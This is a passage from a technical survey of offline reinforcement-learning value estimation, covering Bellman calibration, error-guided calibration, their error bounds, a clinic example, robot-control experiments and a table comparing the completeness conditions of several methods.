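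The method sorts states into bins by their original predictions, replaces each prediction with the average label in its bin, recomputes the labels and repeats. Because the bins stay fixed, averaging the backup of a function that is constant on each bin gives another such function. Completeness therefore holds after averaging, as it does inside BVFT's cells. To correct for the logged policy, the labels combine action weights with a model of the expected label, and they are unbiased if either component is right.

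With B bins and n records, the sampling part of the calibration error is of order √((B/n) ln(n/B)). This guarantee requires neither completeness nor realizability. Accuracy is a different matter. The distance from v to the true value function is at most

( √C_v/(1 − γ) ) · ( calibration error + error of the best function of v ),

where C_v measures coverage in the averaged process. Calibration can reduce the first error but not the second.

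Suppose half the clinic's second-visit patients have improved. A predictor that gives improved patients 0.7 and the others 0.5 ranks them correctly but on the wrong scale, and calibration corrects its predictions to the true values, 0.9 and 0.4. If a predictor instead gives everyone 0.6, calibration moves that prediction to the average, 0.65, which is calibrated but still off by 0.25 for every patient.

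Experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show the same distinction. For a reasonably well-trained value function, calibration reduced the calibration error by 21 to 23 per cent, depending on how van der Laan and Kallus estimated it. The error in the policy's overall value fell by only about 2 per cent.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) groups states by predicted error instead. The method needs a small additional sample, collected under the target policy, to train a model of the label minus the original prediction. It then forms bins from the model's output and adds one correction per bin. In the clinic example, the error model can separate improved patients, for whom 0.6 is too low, from the others, for whom it is too high, and the corrections of 0.3 and −0.2 are then exact.

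In longer processes, the guarantee again depends on a form of completeness. One-step labels give the Bellman error at a state, but the prediction error also depends on Bellman errors at later states. Morimura's bound therefore includes γ ε_BE M/(1 − γ)², multiplied by a coverage factor. M is the error model's largest output, and ε_BE is the unsquared inherent Bellman error of the functions of the model's output. With γ = 0.9, M = 1 and ε_BE = 0.01, the term is 0.9 before the coverage factor, and a more accurate error model doesn't remove it. Training on complete returns avoids the term but requires full episodes. In tests on a synthetic process, a customer-management simulator and three robot-control tasks, the method always improved the original predictor, including cases where ordinary calibration made it worse.

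### The conditions side by side

The rates below show only the dependence on the target error ε̄. The errors differ in kind, so the rates are not a ranking.

| Method | Purpose | Condition in place of completeness | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (BVFT) | Finding a policy | Q* in F; data cover every possible next state | 1/ε̄⁴ | Compares all pairs of candidates |
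| Density ratios (PRO-RL) | Finding a policy | Optimal ratio and multiplier of the penalized problem in their classes | 1/ε̄⁶, or 1/ε̄⁴ against the penalized optimum | Max-min problem; choice of penalty |
| Whole trajectories | Both | Linear value functions for all policies; concentrability | 1/ε̄² | High powers of H, d and C; no known efficient algorithm for finding a policy |
| Incompleteness factor | Evaluation, with an extension to finding a policy | Q^π in F; β below 1 | 1/((1 − β)² ε̄²) | Minimax problem; β unknown |
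| Occupancy weighting with FORE | Evaluation | Q^π and the occupancy ratio in their classes; convex F | Depends on both classes | Estimating the weights |
| Bellman calibration | Correcting an evaluation | None on the original class for calibration; an informative predictor for accuracy | About 1/ε̄³ with n^(1/3) bins | Cannot restore distinctions that the predictor lacks |
| Error-guided calibration | Correcting an evaluation | An accurate error model; near-completeness of its output if trained on one-step labels | Depends on the error model | A new sample from the target policy |
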